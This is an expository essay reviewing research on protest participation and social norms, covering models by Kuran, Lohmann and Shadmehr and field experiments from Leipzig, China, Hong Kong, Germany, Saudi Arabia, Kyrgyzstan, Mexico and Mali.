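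Kuran's citizens can change sides without learning anything new about the government. They also have no reason to free-ride, because they join for the sake of their own reputation and integrity. In Lohmann's models, people care about the political result, so they may leave the protesting to others. Her 1997 article gives an example with ten people, of whom at least three must revolt. Success is worth 1 to everyone, and each person's private cost of taking part is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person joins if their cost is below the probability that exactly two of the other nine join, because their choice decides the outcome only in that case. There are three stable patterns: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 0.04, or each person joins with a probability of about 0.28.

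So some people may join out of self-interest even when they could free-ride. But this explanation works much better for ten people than for a city. If 70,000 out of 500,000 people are needed for a protest to succeed, and each decides independently, a person's chance of being the decisive marcher is never more than about one in 600. Lohmann acknowledged that turnouts in the thousands or millions are a challenge to this approach.

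In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern argued instead that people take part because they overestimate their own influence. A survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents seemed to support them, as many respondents said that their actions had made a difference. Lohmann replied that the respondents might have been right about their influence. She also objected that the survey took place in late 1990, when everyone knew that the protests had succeeded. Opp answered that surveys still reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. That may be so, but a survey taken a year later is a poor guide to what frightened people believed before the protests succeeded.

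The two theories also differ on what happens after protests succeed. Kuran's model predicts that people will keep supporting the opposition openly, because it has become the safe side. Lohmann's predicts that crowds will shrink once they have nothing new to reveal, and the Monday demonstrations did slowly die out. This only weakly supports Lohmann's model, though, because people also stop demonstrating when they have got what they wanted.

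### Television, and why failures matter

All these models can explain Leipzig after the fact, which is one reason a successful uprising is weak evidence for any of them. Someone who studies only successes cannot tell whether the same conditions were present on many other days when nothing happened. In Granovetter's imaginary city, more than half of the crowds fail even though they come from the same population as the crowds that riot. A better test is to compare places with a supposed cause of protest to places without it, and count the places that stayed quiet.

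East German media ignored the protests at first and then denounced them, but most East Germans could watch West German news. Many people assumed that news of one successful march had encouraged the next. This could be tested because hills and distance from the transmitters left parts of the north-east and most of the Dresden district without a usable signal.

Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties that could not receive West German television with similar counties that could. Protest spread at about the same rate in both, and *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with both Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern then carried out a larger study, described in *How did West German TV affect East German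 protests?* (Good Authority, 2015). They used 2,734 protest events from September 1989 to March 1990, taken largely from police and Stasi records, and estimated television signal strength from terrain maps. After controlling for more than 20 other differences between counties, they again found no effect, including in the period before the Wall opened, when other news was scarcer.

In early October, violent mass protests broke out around Dresden's main station after the government closed the border with Czechoslovakia and sent trains of refugees through the city. People there could see for themselves that others were angry.

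Television could still have mattered in the country as a whole, despite this comparison. Viewers could have told relatives and colleagues in counties without a signal the news, which would hide the effect, although Crabtree and colleagues tried to allow for protest spreading between neighbouring counties. Television may also have both encouraged and discouraged protest. Kern and Jens Hainmueller, in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), found that East Germans with access to West German television were more satisfied with their lives and more supportive of their government. A person who learned that Leipzigers had marched safely also still did not know whether her own neighbours would march.

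Contemporaries and historians attributed much of the spread of the failed 1953 revolt to RIAS, an American-run radio station in West Berlin. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared municipalities with stronger and weaker reception and found no sign that the broadcasts had spread the protests. They think social ties probably mattered more.

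### Keeping discontent out of sight

East Germany's leaders evidently believed that news coverage mattered. According to a Stasi report in the archive's *Information über Demonstrationen im Anschluss an das Montagsgebet in Leipzig*, the authorities prevented Western journalists from covering the march of 2 October. Before the next march, the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, ordered his officers to block such reporting altogether.

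Chinese censorship of social media offers a way to measure what a government most wants to hide. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors removed about 13% of the posts, which covered 85 topics.

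King and colleagues then sorted sudden bursts of discussion by the event behind each one. During bursts about protests or other events that might bring people together outside the government's control, the share of deleted posts was on average about 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual. Censors removed posts about collective action whether the posts attacked the government or praised it, and they often left harsh criticism of leaders and policies alone. They also removed pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

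This pattern makes sense if the government fears what Kuran described. Citizens can learn from online complaints that others are unhappy, but not that anyone is about to act. But the study measured only deletions, so it cannot show what readers came to expect of one another or whether censorship prevented any protests.

The three researchers then ran an experiment, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), submitting 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese sites. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events, while criticism of the government made no clear difference. Because the researchers assigned the content at random, this is stronger evidence about the censors' rules than the original comparison.

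Later work has qualified the claim that Chinese censors tolerate criticism. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that some of the uncensored criticism was about policies on which the government had asked for comments. After excluding those topics, they found more evidence that censors also remove criticism.

News of protests can have an effect even under censorship. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion microblog posts to measure how closely cities were connected online. Protests and strikes spread more between more closely connected cities, even though hardly any posts openly helped organise them. This differs from the findings on West German television, perhaps because microblogs carry news between ordinary people, who can also see how others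 react to it.

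## Hong Kong, 2016: when expecting a larger crowd keeps people at home

In Leipzig the crowd grew from one Monday to the next, and in China protests spread more between cities with close online ties. Expecting company may explain why people joined, but someone who hears about a protest also learns where it is, what it is about and how angry other people are, and any of these might bring her out. To isolate the effect of expected turnout, researchers have to change that expectation without changing anything else. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tried to do this with students in Hong Kong and found that those who came to expect a larger turnout were less likely to march.

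### A march and three surveys

Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return from Britain to China in 1997. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. The 2016 march had the more modest aims of protesting against the perceived corruption of the territory's leader, C. Y. Leung, and building support for democratic parties before that year's legislative elections. The authorities largely tolerated these marches, although police had previously used batons and tear gas against demonstrators.

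A week before the march, the researchers emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked students whether they planned to go, and to guess what share of the students in the survey planned to go and what share would turn up. The researchers paid HK$10, a little over one US dollar, for a guess within two percentage points of the truth, so students had a reason to report what they expected. About 17% said they would go or probably would.

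The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two-thirds of the students of their guesses about the others' plans and told them that the true figure was 17%. All the students, including the third who were not told, then guessed again how many students would turn up. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who answered all three surveys and had lived in Hong Kong since before high school.

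The students stated their expectations before anyone knew how the protest would go, unlike the Leipzig residents in the survey by Opp, Voss and Gern.

### Why one average would mislead

The average student guessed that 15.8% of the others planned to march, which is close to the truth, but individual guesses varied widely. The news therefore told some students that more people planned to go than they had thought, and others that fewer did. If students respond to expected turnout, these two groups should change their behaviour in opposite directions. They did, and the overall average hid both changes. Of the students who received the news, 3.1% marched, compared with 2.7% of those who did not receive it.

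Cantoni and colleagues therefore split the students by their first guess about the others' plans.

| First guess about others' plans | Received the news? | Share of students they later expected to turn up | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 8.4% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | About 4.5 points higher | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 28.3% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | About 9.5 points lower | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

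The news led students who had guessed low to expect a larger turnout, and it lowered their own attendance by 2.1 percentage points. It led students who had guessed high to expect a smaller turnout, and it raised their own attendance by 6.4 points. In both groups, the students treated one another's participation and their own as strategic substitutes, meaning they were less likely to attend when they expected more of the others to.

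Because the students who received the news were randomly selected, comparisons between informed and uninformed students within each group are fair. Comparisons between low and high guessers are less reliable because the two groups differed from the start. About a quarter of the high guessers had planned to march, against 14% of the low guessers.

Cantoni and colleagues also combined the two changes to estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. They warn against taking this figure too literally, because the news changed more than one expectation. Low guessers who heard it also raised their estimate of citywide turnout by about 13,000 people.

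### Thirty-seven marchers

Only 37 of the students (3%) marched. The larger of the two effects depends on the fact that just one marched among the 113 high guessers who did not receive the news. Had they marched at the same rate as the informed high guessers, about eight would have gone. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 19 high guessers who marched had been split at random between the informed and uninformed groups, the uninformed group would have had one or none less than 1% of the time.

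The result for the low guessers is weaker, statistically significant only at the 10% level. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as the theory of substitutes predicts, and the news had the largest effect on students whose first guesses were furthest from 17%. Both patterns support the finding, though the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The researchers also relied on students to report honestly whether they had gone. To see whether students hid sensitive views, they asked some of them directly and asked others in a way that concealed each person's answer. Students were about as willing to express support for Hong Kong's independence when asked directly as when their answers were concealed. They did hide support for political violence when asked directly, which suggests that the concealed method worked. Someone who openly favours independence would probably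 also admit to attending a legal march. A wish to please the researchers is also a poor explanation, since students who heard that more people planned to go than they had thought would then have been more likely to claim they had gone.

The news that 17% of the students planned to march was true, but it was a poor forecast of turnout. Very few marched, perhaps partly because Lam Wing-kee, who had been due to lead the march, announced that morning that he was withdrawing out of fear for his safety. Lam was a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had arrested and later returned. Even the low guessers who weren't given the news had expected more than twice the eventual turnout, so the news moved low guessers further from the truth. The comparison is still valid, because a student's decision depends on what she expects. But the experiment measured the effect of changing people's beliefs, not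 necessarily of making them more accurate.

The news was also private, so a student who received it learned about the others' plans but not whether the others had learned the same thing. The experiment therefore changed students' expectations of how many others would march, but it did not create common knowledge. Announcing the same figure in front of everyone might have had a different effect.

### Why a bigger crowd might put people off

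Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the students' behaviour and offer some evidence for each. One is free-riding. A large march could achieve something through its size alone, for instance by showing the government and other citizens that the movement was still strong. A student who expected plenty of people to come could leave it to them. Consistent with this, students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even after the researchers controlled for political views. But generous people may have other reasons to protest.

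Fear is another possible reason. The survey shows that the students believed a larger protest was more likely to win democratic reforms, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. If the risk of a crackdown mattered more to them, expecting a larger crowd would keep them at home. The survey does not show which belief mattered more.

The remaining explanation is reputation. Joining a small protest shows more commitment than joining a huge one, so people who want to show their friends where they stand may prefer the small one. Some marchers had learned that fewer people planned to go than they had thought, and their friends were more strongly opposed to the authorities than the friends of uninformed marchers were. But this comparison includes only 18 marchers in one group and 11 in the other. A survey of 59 people who attended the 2017 march is also ambiguous. Being politically active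 was an important part of their identity for 27 of them, who gave this as a reason for going, but 28 said they had believed the march would produce political change.

Other protests may work differently. The Hong Kong students could expect another march the following year, and the authorities allowed small protests but might not have allowed a very large one. Where all protest is illegal, people can expect a crackdown whatever the size of the crowd, and a larger crowd reduces each person's risk. Cantoni and colleagues therefore think that expecting a larger crowd makes people more likely to join one-off uprisings that either topple a government or end in defeat, such as those of the Arab Spring. They also accept that it could have this effect at the Hong Kong march itself if turnout were different.

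### How many people the goal requires

Shadmehr (2021) argues in *Protest Puzzles* that the difference depends on how ambitious the protesters' goal is. In his model, everyone benefits from a successful protest, whether or not they joined, so a person joins only for the chance that her participation will decide the outcome.

Suppose that *N* other people each join with probability *p*, and that one more person makes the difference if exactly a share *q* of them join. The probability of this is proportional to

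*p*^(*qN*) (1 − *p*)^((1 − *q*)*N*),

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. This is the same rise and fall as in the ten-person example. If a march needs 5% of potential protesters and people already expect 10%, a higher forecast tells each of them that she is less likely to matter. If it needs 60%, the same forecast makes her participation seem more useful.

The full model is more realistic because people's decisions are not independent. Each person's cost of protesting has a part that everyone shares, such as how harshly the police behave, and a part that is her own. Shadmehr finds that people's choices are substitutes if the required share is below a certain level and complements if it is above. For an ordinary bell-shaped distribution of private costs, that level is one half. Hardly any uprising has drawn half of a country's population, so for revolutions to count as coordination problems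 in this model, *N* has to mean the people who might seriously consider joining rather than all citizens.

The model also offers an explanation for why self-interested people join a crowd of thousands, which Lohmann could not easily explain. The person who is just willing to join considers every level of turnout equally likely, as the marginal citizen does in Morris and Shin's global game. Her chance of being decisive is therefore 1 in *N* + 1. This is tiny in a large city, but a success also benefits more people there. Suppose she has a million fellow citizens and values a benefit to each of them at HK$20. A one-in-a-million chance of securing the total of HK$20 million is worth about HK$20 to her, so she will march if marching costs her less than that.

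As a result, a government can become more likely to fall when it takes more people to topple it, because citizens then think they are needed. Shadmehr finds this only for some combinations of costs and prior beliefs.

His account fits the modest aims of the 2016 march, but the Hong Kong data cannot confirm it, because Cantoni and colleagues did not ask students how likely they thought they were to make a difference. Fear of a crackdown would have produced the same behaviour. The July 2026 laboratory experiment on reporting harmful content supports his account better. The researchers varied the number of reports required, and the effect of more similar information changed direction depending on that number.

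### Rallies for and against the AfD

Two groups can also respond to the same kind of news in opposite ways. In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) studied two rallies that the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) held in Berlin and Erfurt, and the counter-rallies that left-wing groups organised. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 897 likely supporters of the AfD rallies and 567 likely supporters of the counter-rallies.

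The researchers gave everyone either a high or a low forecast of the turnout at each rally, chosen at random. In Berlin, for example, the forecasts were 10,000 and 5,000, both based on estimates from people such as police, organisers and journalists. Because everyone received a forecast and the choice was random, they did not need to split people by their earlier guesses the way Cantoni and colleagues had.

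AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own rally were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would definitely attend. Counter-rally supporters who saw the high forecast for theirs were 5.8 points more likely to say so. The forecast for the opposing rally had no clear effect on either group.

To explain the difference, Hager and colleagues surveyed a new sample of supporters seven weeks after the Erfurt rally. Left-wing supporters knew more people who had been to rallies and were more likely to say they enjoyed taking part. The two sides did not differ significantly in how effective they thought rallies were or in their willingness to take risks. Perhaps the left-wing activists were looking forward to the company, while the AfD supporters cared more about the result and were willing to leave the work to others. But the AfD supporters were also joining a rally their own side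 had called, while the left-wing activists were responding to one. With only these two pairs of rallies, we cannot tell whether politics or this difference in roles mattered.

The larger weakness is that these are statements of intention. Anyone who sent a photograph from the rally had a chance to win a €50 voucher, but only about 3% of the Berlin sample sent one, and nobody in Erfurt did. In Hong Kong, many more students planned to march than went, so a change in intentions may not lead to a similar change in attendance.

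### The climate strike of September 2019

For *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne about a climate protest, and asked about attendance. The protest was the global strike of 20 September 2019, to which Fridays for Future, a movement started by young people, had invited adults of all ages. About 166 of the adults surveyed (11%) took part, a larger number than in the Hong Kong experiment.

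The researchers copied the Hong Kong design. In the two weeks before the strike, people guessed what share of the others in the survey planned to go. Later, a random two-thirds learned the true figure for their city, which was between 32.5% and 36.7%. This raised expected turnout by 4.2 percentage points among those who had guessed too low and lowered it by 5.5 points among the rest. The researchers estimated that each extra point of expected turnout reduced a person's probability of taking part by 0.67 points. This implies that learning the true figure reduced attendance by nearly 3 points among those who had guessed too low.

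The estimate assumes that the news affected attendance only by changing expected turnout. If people also took the figure as a sign of how worthwhile the protest was, the estimate combines both effects. The discouraging effect of expecting a larger crowd would then probably be stronger than estimated, since learning that a protest is popular should make it more attractive. Attendance was again self-reported, and technical problems delayed the final survey until December, more than two months after the strike.

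In the raw data, people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to take part, so without the experiment the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion. The same pattern appeared among the AfD supporters, even though a higher forecast made them less willing to attend. People who intend to protest may assume that others feel as they do or mix with others who are going. A survey finding that protesters expect large crowds therefore doesn't show that the expectation made them take part.

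### Party canvassers

Canvassing offers no safety in numbers and carries no risk of a crackdown, so free-riding should be easier to see. For *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (2022), Hager, Hensel and colleagues worked with a major party in a western European country before a national election. The party sent its supporters a survey about the campaign, and 1,411 responded without knowing they were part of an experiment. Half learned that 37% of party members planned to canvass door to door. Most were surprised, since the median guess had been 10%.

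Those who received the news planned to canvass for about one day less than the others, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The party had asked volunteers to record each visit in a phone app, so the researchers could also measure how much people canvassed. Supporters who had received the news knocked on an average of 22 doors, 38% fewer than the others' average of 35, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The news had no clear effect on whether people canvassed at all, so it seems to have led volunteers to do less rather than to stay away.

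The results for supporters who had guessed too high, about a fifth of all supporters, do not fit this pattern. The news lowered their expectations, so it should have made them more likely to attend. If anything, they became less likely to, although the group was too small for a reliable estimate.

The reduction came mainly from people with weak ties to the party, such as non-members and those who had never canvassed for it. Supporters with stronger ties showed no consistent tendency to cut back. The strength of people's ties was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the two groups might explain this result.

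In a separate survey, the researchers asked 150 activists from various parties what they would do if they learned others were doing more. About 35% said they would do less, 18% said they would do more, and the rest said they would not change. Most of those who would do less gave free-riding as a reason. Those who would do more often mentioned enjoyment or a stronger sense of belonging, and about a quarter of them thought their own efforts would achieve more.

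The party's organisers had assumed that enthusiasm would spread from one supporter to another, and had been sending messages such as "Everybody goes from door to door! Participate as well!" On this evidence, such messages may have discouraged the less committed supporters, whom the party most needed to persuade.

### Friends and strangers

The Hong Kong students learned about the plans of their fellow students in general, most of whom they did not know. Friends may matter in a different way. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) examines what keeps people coming back to a movement. The researchers offered some students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, a five-minute task that required them to attend. They made other students a similar offer to measure crowding in metro stations the following weekend, to check that money alone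 did not explain the results.

The researchers also varied what share of the students on the same course and in the same year received the offer to attend the march. In some groups nobody or almost nobody received it, and in others half or three-quarters did. The offer increased attendance in 2017 by a similar amount in all groups. A year later, however, the students who had received it were more likely to march again only if at least half of their group had received it too.

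In those groups, students who had received the offer made more friends among politically active people, and more of them marched as planned. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing sign that the students' political opinions or beliefs about others had changed, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule this out. They suggest that news about a large population makes people more likely to free-ride or worry about a crackdown, while friends make protesting more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

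This would reconcile the two Hong Kong experiments, but the first changed what students expected of others, while the second changed which students went. A result from the first experiment also complicates the distinction. The news about turnout had a larger effect on the attendance of students who expected a close friend to march. Cantoni and colleagues think these students were the closest to going, and so the easiest to sway in either direction. Either way, expecting a larger crowd still affected students who expected a friend to be there.

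The same difficulty affects research from other countries. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the spread of the social network VK increased protest in Russia in 2011. González found that secondary-school students in Chile were more likely to miss school on national protest days that year if others in their social networks did. Both results show that people influence one another, but neither isolates beliefs about turnout. Russians who joined VK could see that others were going, but they could also learn when and where to protest or read about election fraud. Chilean students whose friends skipped school might have joined them for company, regardless of how large a march they expected.

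### When each effect appears

Expecting a larger crowd is most likely to keep people at home when they think the action can succeed without them. This is plausible for a march meant to show that a movement is still alive, and for canvassing, where one volunteer can knock on the doors another misses. It can also keep people at home where the authorities tolerate small protests but may crack down on large ones. People with few friends in the movement also have less reason to turn up for the company.

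Expecting a larger crowd should encourage people to take part when success requires more people than are likely to come, or when the authorities will use force anyway and a crowd offers some protection. It may also encourage people who go partly to be with others, as the left-wing activists in Germany perhaps did.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The evidence that social ties matter comes mostly from comparing people who may also differ in other ways, and the evidence that the number of participants required matters comes from models and laboratory experiments. The claim about repression is the least tested, because the Hong Kong march, the German protests and the canvassing were all legal. A Leipziger who heard on the morning of 9 October 1989 that 70,000 others were coming would have faced a very different decision from a Hong Kong student who heard that 17% of the others planned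 to march.

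## Saudi Arabia and Kyrgyzstan: correcting beliefs about what others think

The Hong Kong students and the party canvassers learned what other people planned to do, and some then left the work to those people. Learning what others approve of should have a different effect. A woman who wants a job, or a say in village politics, may hold back because she expects her neighbours to condemn her. Learning that most of them would not gives her one less reason to hold back. Researchers have therefore looked for cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately accept something they think others reject, and tested whether learning the truth changes what people do.

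### Saudi husbands

In Saudi Arabia, the custom of guardianship usually gives a husband the final word on whether his wife takes a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked young married men what they thought of women working outside the home, and gave them a financial incentive to guess accurately what similar men thought. According to *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), 87% of them supported women working, but the men substantially underestimated one another's support, even among their own neighbours.

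Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random selection of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Signing up had a cost, so it was a more serious commitment than a survey answer. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home and to have had an interview. The researchers also ran an experiment with women whom a local company was recruiting. Learning the real level of support led some of them to switch from a temporary job at home to a better-paid version outside it.

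A wife can take a job even if no other wife does, so these husbands needed only other men's good opinion. This is a simpler problem than a protest or a strike, where people need others to act with them. Applications and interviews are also only steps towards employment.

How people misjudge others' views depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh two of the original questions and found largely the same underestimation. The pattern was markedly different on three other questions, about how a woman's job affects her family. A man who learns that 87% of other men accept in principle that women work still doesn't know what they would think of a mother who leaves small children with a relative.

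### The gap on climate action

People also underestimate one another's willingness to act on climate change. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted more political action. They also asked people what share of their compatriots would give the money. The average guess across countries was 43%, according to Our World in Data, and people guessed too low in every country.

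Andre and colleagues think this gap holds back climate action, because many people contribute only if they expect others to. In the ten-person example, correcting the error would change a person's decision, because it would raise their estimate from 43% to 69%, past the break-even point of about 54%.

The survey measured the gap but did not test the effect of closing it, and closing it could also reduce participation. When adults in four German cities learned that more people planned to join the 2019 climate strike than they had thought, they became less likely to go. They had learned about others' plans, whereas the survey asked about willingness. Still, a person who hears that 69% of her compatriots would give may conclude that her 1% isn't needed.

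Even people who want to join others may not respond to a private correction, because each may assume the rest still believe the old figure.

The Saudi experiment may have avoided this problem by accident. As Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, the men took the survey in the same room at the same time, so each may have assumed that the others were getting the same information.

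### Village meetings in Kyrgyzstan

Esenaliev and colleagues designed an experiment that separates news about other people's opinions from news about what other people have heard. They worked with 5,201 women in 150 villages in rural Kyrgyzstan. Opinion there about women in politics was hard to judge because the country had introduced a 30% quota for women in parliament in 2007 and in local councils in 2019, while conservative Islam, which favours traditional roles, was spreading.

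Of the women interviewed, 92% wanted women to be more active in politics, but the interviewees underestimated this support, guessing on average that 69% of Kyrgyz women agreed. They expected their neighbours to guess even lower, at 61%. They thought men were much less supportive, guessing 43%, and expected their neighbours to say 41%.

The researchers asked 13 social scientists who study Kyrgyzstan how many people wanted women to be more active. They then randomly gave each woman either the lowest estimate, 1 in 10, or the highest, 7 in 10. Both estimates were real, but at least one had to be far from the truth. The experiment therefore compares encouraging news with discouraging news, whereas the Saudi men received a correction.

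About half the women in each group also heard that the researchers had told many of their neighbours the same thing. This gave them reason to change their third-order beliefs, meaning what they thought their neighbours believed about other people's opinions.

A few days later, a local organisation and the village health committee held a meeting about grants for community projects. Sign-in sheets showed that 17.5% of the women came. Attendance was public. Of the women questioned later, 67% agreed that other villagers would know if they attended such a meeting, and only 9% disagreed. Women's stated plans were a poor guide to whether they would attend. Among those who heard nothing about their neighbours, 88% said they would come and fewer than 19% did, which is a reason for caution about the climate survey too.

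| Expert's estimate of support | Attended after hearing only the estimate | Change in attendance when women also heard that neighbours knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19.3% | 3.6 points lower (*p* = 0.006) |
| 7 in 10 | 17.6% | 1.4 points lower (*p* = 0.31) |

In this table, *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

Hearing the higher estimate raised women's guesses about support in their own village by 4.1 percentage points relative to hearing the lower one, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives the difference as 5.1. But the higher estimate did not bring more women to the meeting. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, attendance was 1.3 percentage points lower among women who heard the higher estimate, which could easily be due to chance.

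Hearing that neighbours knew moved the gap between the two groups by 3 points in the expected direction (*p* = 0.098). This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in ten. Chance would much less often produce the 3.6-point fall among the discouraged women. That fall shows that these women responded to hearing about their neighbours, but only the 3-point shift tests whether they responded more than the encouraged women did.

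The encouraged women also started out behind, so after the shift they were less than two points ahead. For an organiser, the more important result is that publicity did not raise attendance in either group. Attendance was highest among women who heard the discouraging estimate and were told nothing about their neighbours.

Publicity may have added less to the effect of the encouraging estimate. Women who heard that estimate raised their guesses about their neighbours' beliefs by 3.3 points even when the researchers said nothing about the neighbours. They may have assumed that the neighbours had heard it too, as the students in Rome seem to have done with private advice. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some women learned that their neighbours had heard a more favourable estimate than the women had expected them to give, and the women's attendance still did not change.

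### Fear of scorn

Esenaliev and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a villager reacts to a woman's activism only if his own opinion matches what he takes to be the opinion of the village. A man who disapproves of her will scorn her if he thinks the village is on his side, and otherwise keep quiet. Someone who approves will praise her only if he thinks others approve as well. The woman attends if

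*v* − *c* × P(scorn) + *b* × P(praise) > 0,

where *v* is what the meeting is worth to her apart from other people's reactions, *c* is the cost of being scorned and *b* is the benefit of being praised.

Suppose *v* is 1 and *c* is 4, and set praise aside. She thinks an influential neighbour disapproves of her going with probability 0.8, and believes the village agrees with him with probability 0.2. If these are independent, he will scorn her with probability 0.16. Her expected loss is 0.64, which is less than *v*, so she goes. Then she hears that the researchers have told her neighbours about widespread opposition. She raises the 0.2 to 0.6 but keeps the 0.8, because she has learned nothing new about what the neighbour himself thinks. The probability of scorn rises to 0.48 and her expected loss to 1.92, which is more than *v*, so she stays at home.

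To look for this mechanism, the researchers returned 10 to 12 months later and questioned 3,760 women in the same villages. They asked each woman to imagine that she supported or opposed women's activism, that the other villagers agreed or disagreed with her, and that she saw women attending the meeting. She then said whether she would praise the attendees, punish them or do nothing.

Among women who imagined opposing the activism, about 0.3% said they would punish those who attended if the village disagreed with that view. The share was 1.1 percentage points higher if the village agreed. Among women who imagined supporting the activism, the village's opinion made no clear difference to either praise or punishment. This matches the pattern of attendance, but the difference in punishment amounts to only about ten of the roughly 1,940 women who imagined opposing the activism. More than half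 of the women asked to imagine opposing it said they would praise those who went, which suggests that many answered from their own convictions.

The women's descriptions of scorn and praise help explain why only discouraging news had a stronger effect when it was public. They mentioned public scolding more often than any other punishment (44%), but mentioned public and private praise equally often (34% each). People have to consider whether bystanders will side with them when they scold someone in public, but not when they praise someone in private.

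The discouraging news may also have persuaded some women that they should stay out of politics, but this probably explains only a small part of its effect on attendance. Women who heard that their neighbours knew about the low estimate were 5.1 points less likely to favour women's activism when the researchers returned. Taking these opinions into account reduced the estimated effect on attendance by no more than 15%.

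Free-riding may also have weakened the effect of the encouraging estimate. Only women were invited to the meeting. Some heard an estimate of women's support, and others heard an estimate of men's. When neighbours weren't mentioned, the encouraging estimate lowered attendance by about 3 points if it was about women and had almost no effect if it was about men. The 3-point drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), but it is also what we would expect if some women stayed away because they thought many others would come.

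None of this lastingly changed the gap between the encouraged and discouraged women, measured by who later attended training sessions or applied for a grant. Esenaliev and colleagues had not expected it to. Women in the same village had heard contradictory estimates and had months to compare them.

### A village loudspeaker in Mexico

Publicity can also strengthen a message that campaigners want people to accept. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias 2019) studied a campaign against domestic violence in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. The campaign used an hour-long audio drama about a young couple from the village, in which the husband is loving at first and gradually becomes violent. The script also included lines saying that the people of Quialana believe it is wrong to beat women.

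The village had no radio station, so the drama was played from a loudspeaker on the town hall. Hills kept the sound from reaching some houses. Within the loudspeaker's reach, Arias invited a random selection of households to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while the others could listen at home. Beyond its reach, a random selection of households received the drama on a CD, and the rest received nothing. Staff presented the CDs as an exclusive preview, so that listeners would not think their neighbours had heard the drama.

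Over the next few days Arias surveyed 340 people. The table compares each group with the households that received nothing, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first result is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| How the drama arrived | Belief that the village sees violence against women as a serious problem | Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | Signed a petition for a support group |
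|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the cafeteria | 0.63 higher | 14 points higher | 16 points higher |
| Loudspeaker only | 0.43 higher | 10 points higher | 1 point higher |
| Private CD | 0.14 lower | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |

None of the differences for the CD is distinguishable from chance. Like the Kyrgyz women who heard only the estimate, the people with the CD heard a claim about what others thought, and it did not change what they did. The loudspeaker changed beliefs about the village but had no visible effect on signatures. The invitation to the cafeteria raised signatures as well, even though only about one in four invited households sent anyone. Knowing about the meeting may have mattered, or people may have talked about the drama afterwards.

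The comparison between public and private delivery is weaker than it looks. Arias chose at random who received an invitation and who received a CD, but the terrain determined which houses could hear the loudspeaker. The two parts of the village were similar in the characteristics Arias could check, and the results were similar when limited to houses within 300 metres of the town hall. Residents of the two parts could still have differed in their attitudes to violence from the start. Only 59 people in the survey came from households with the CD, so it could have missed a modest effect of private listening. The public broadcast may also have taught people which answers were now respectable without changing what happens at home.

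The broadcast had an unwanted effect. People invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic than those who had the CD about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast made it public both that the village rejects violence against women and that such violence is common there. Listeners may also have expected some men to respond violently if more women spoke out. The drama included no information about where to get help, which may have added to the pessimism.

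### Voters in Mali and Benin

Voting for a better politician can be a coordination problem when villages expect rewards for supporting the winner. A voter who abandons her village's candidate gains nothing if she does so alone, and the village may lose if too few others follow her.

*Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?* (Gottlieb, 2012) tested a civics course that taught villagers in Mali what local government could and should do for them, in an experiment across 95 localities. According to IGC's *Peasants into Democrats?*, people who learned this became more likely to vote based on a politician's performance and less likely to vote based on family ties or gifts. The course's public setting was a key factor, and people changed their votes more when they expected the rest of the community to do the same. The course also worked better where most of the villages in a locality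 received it.

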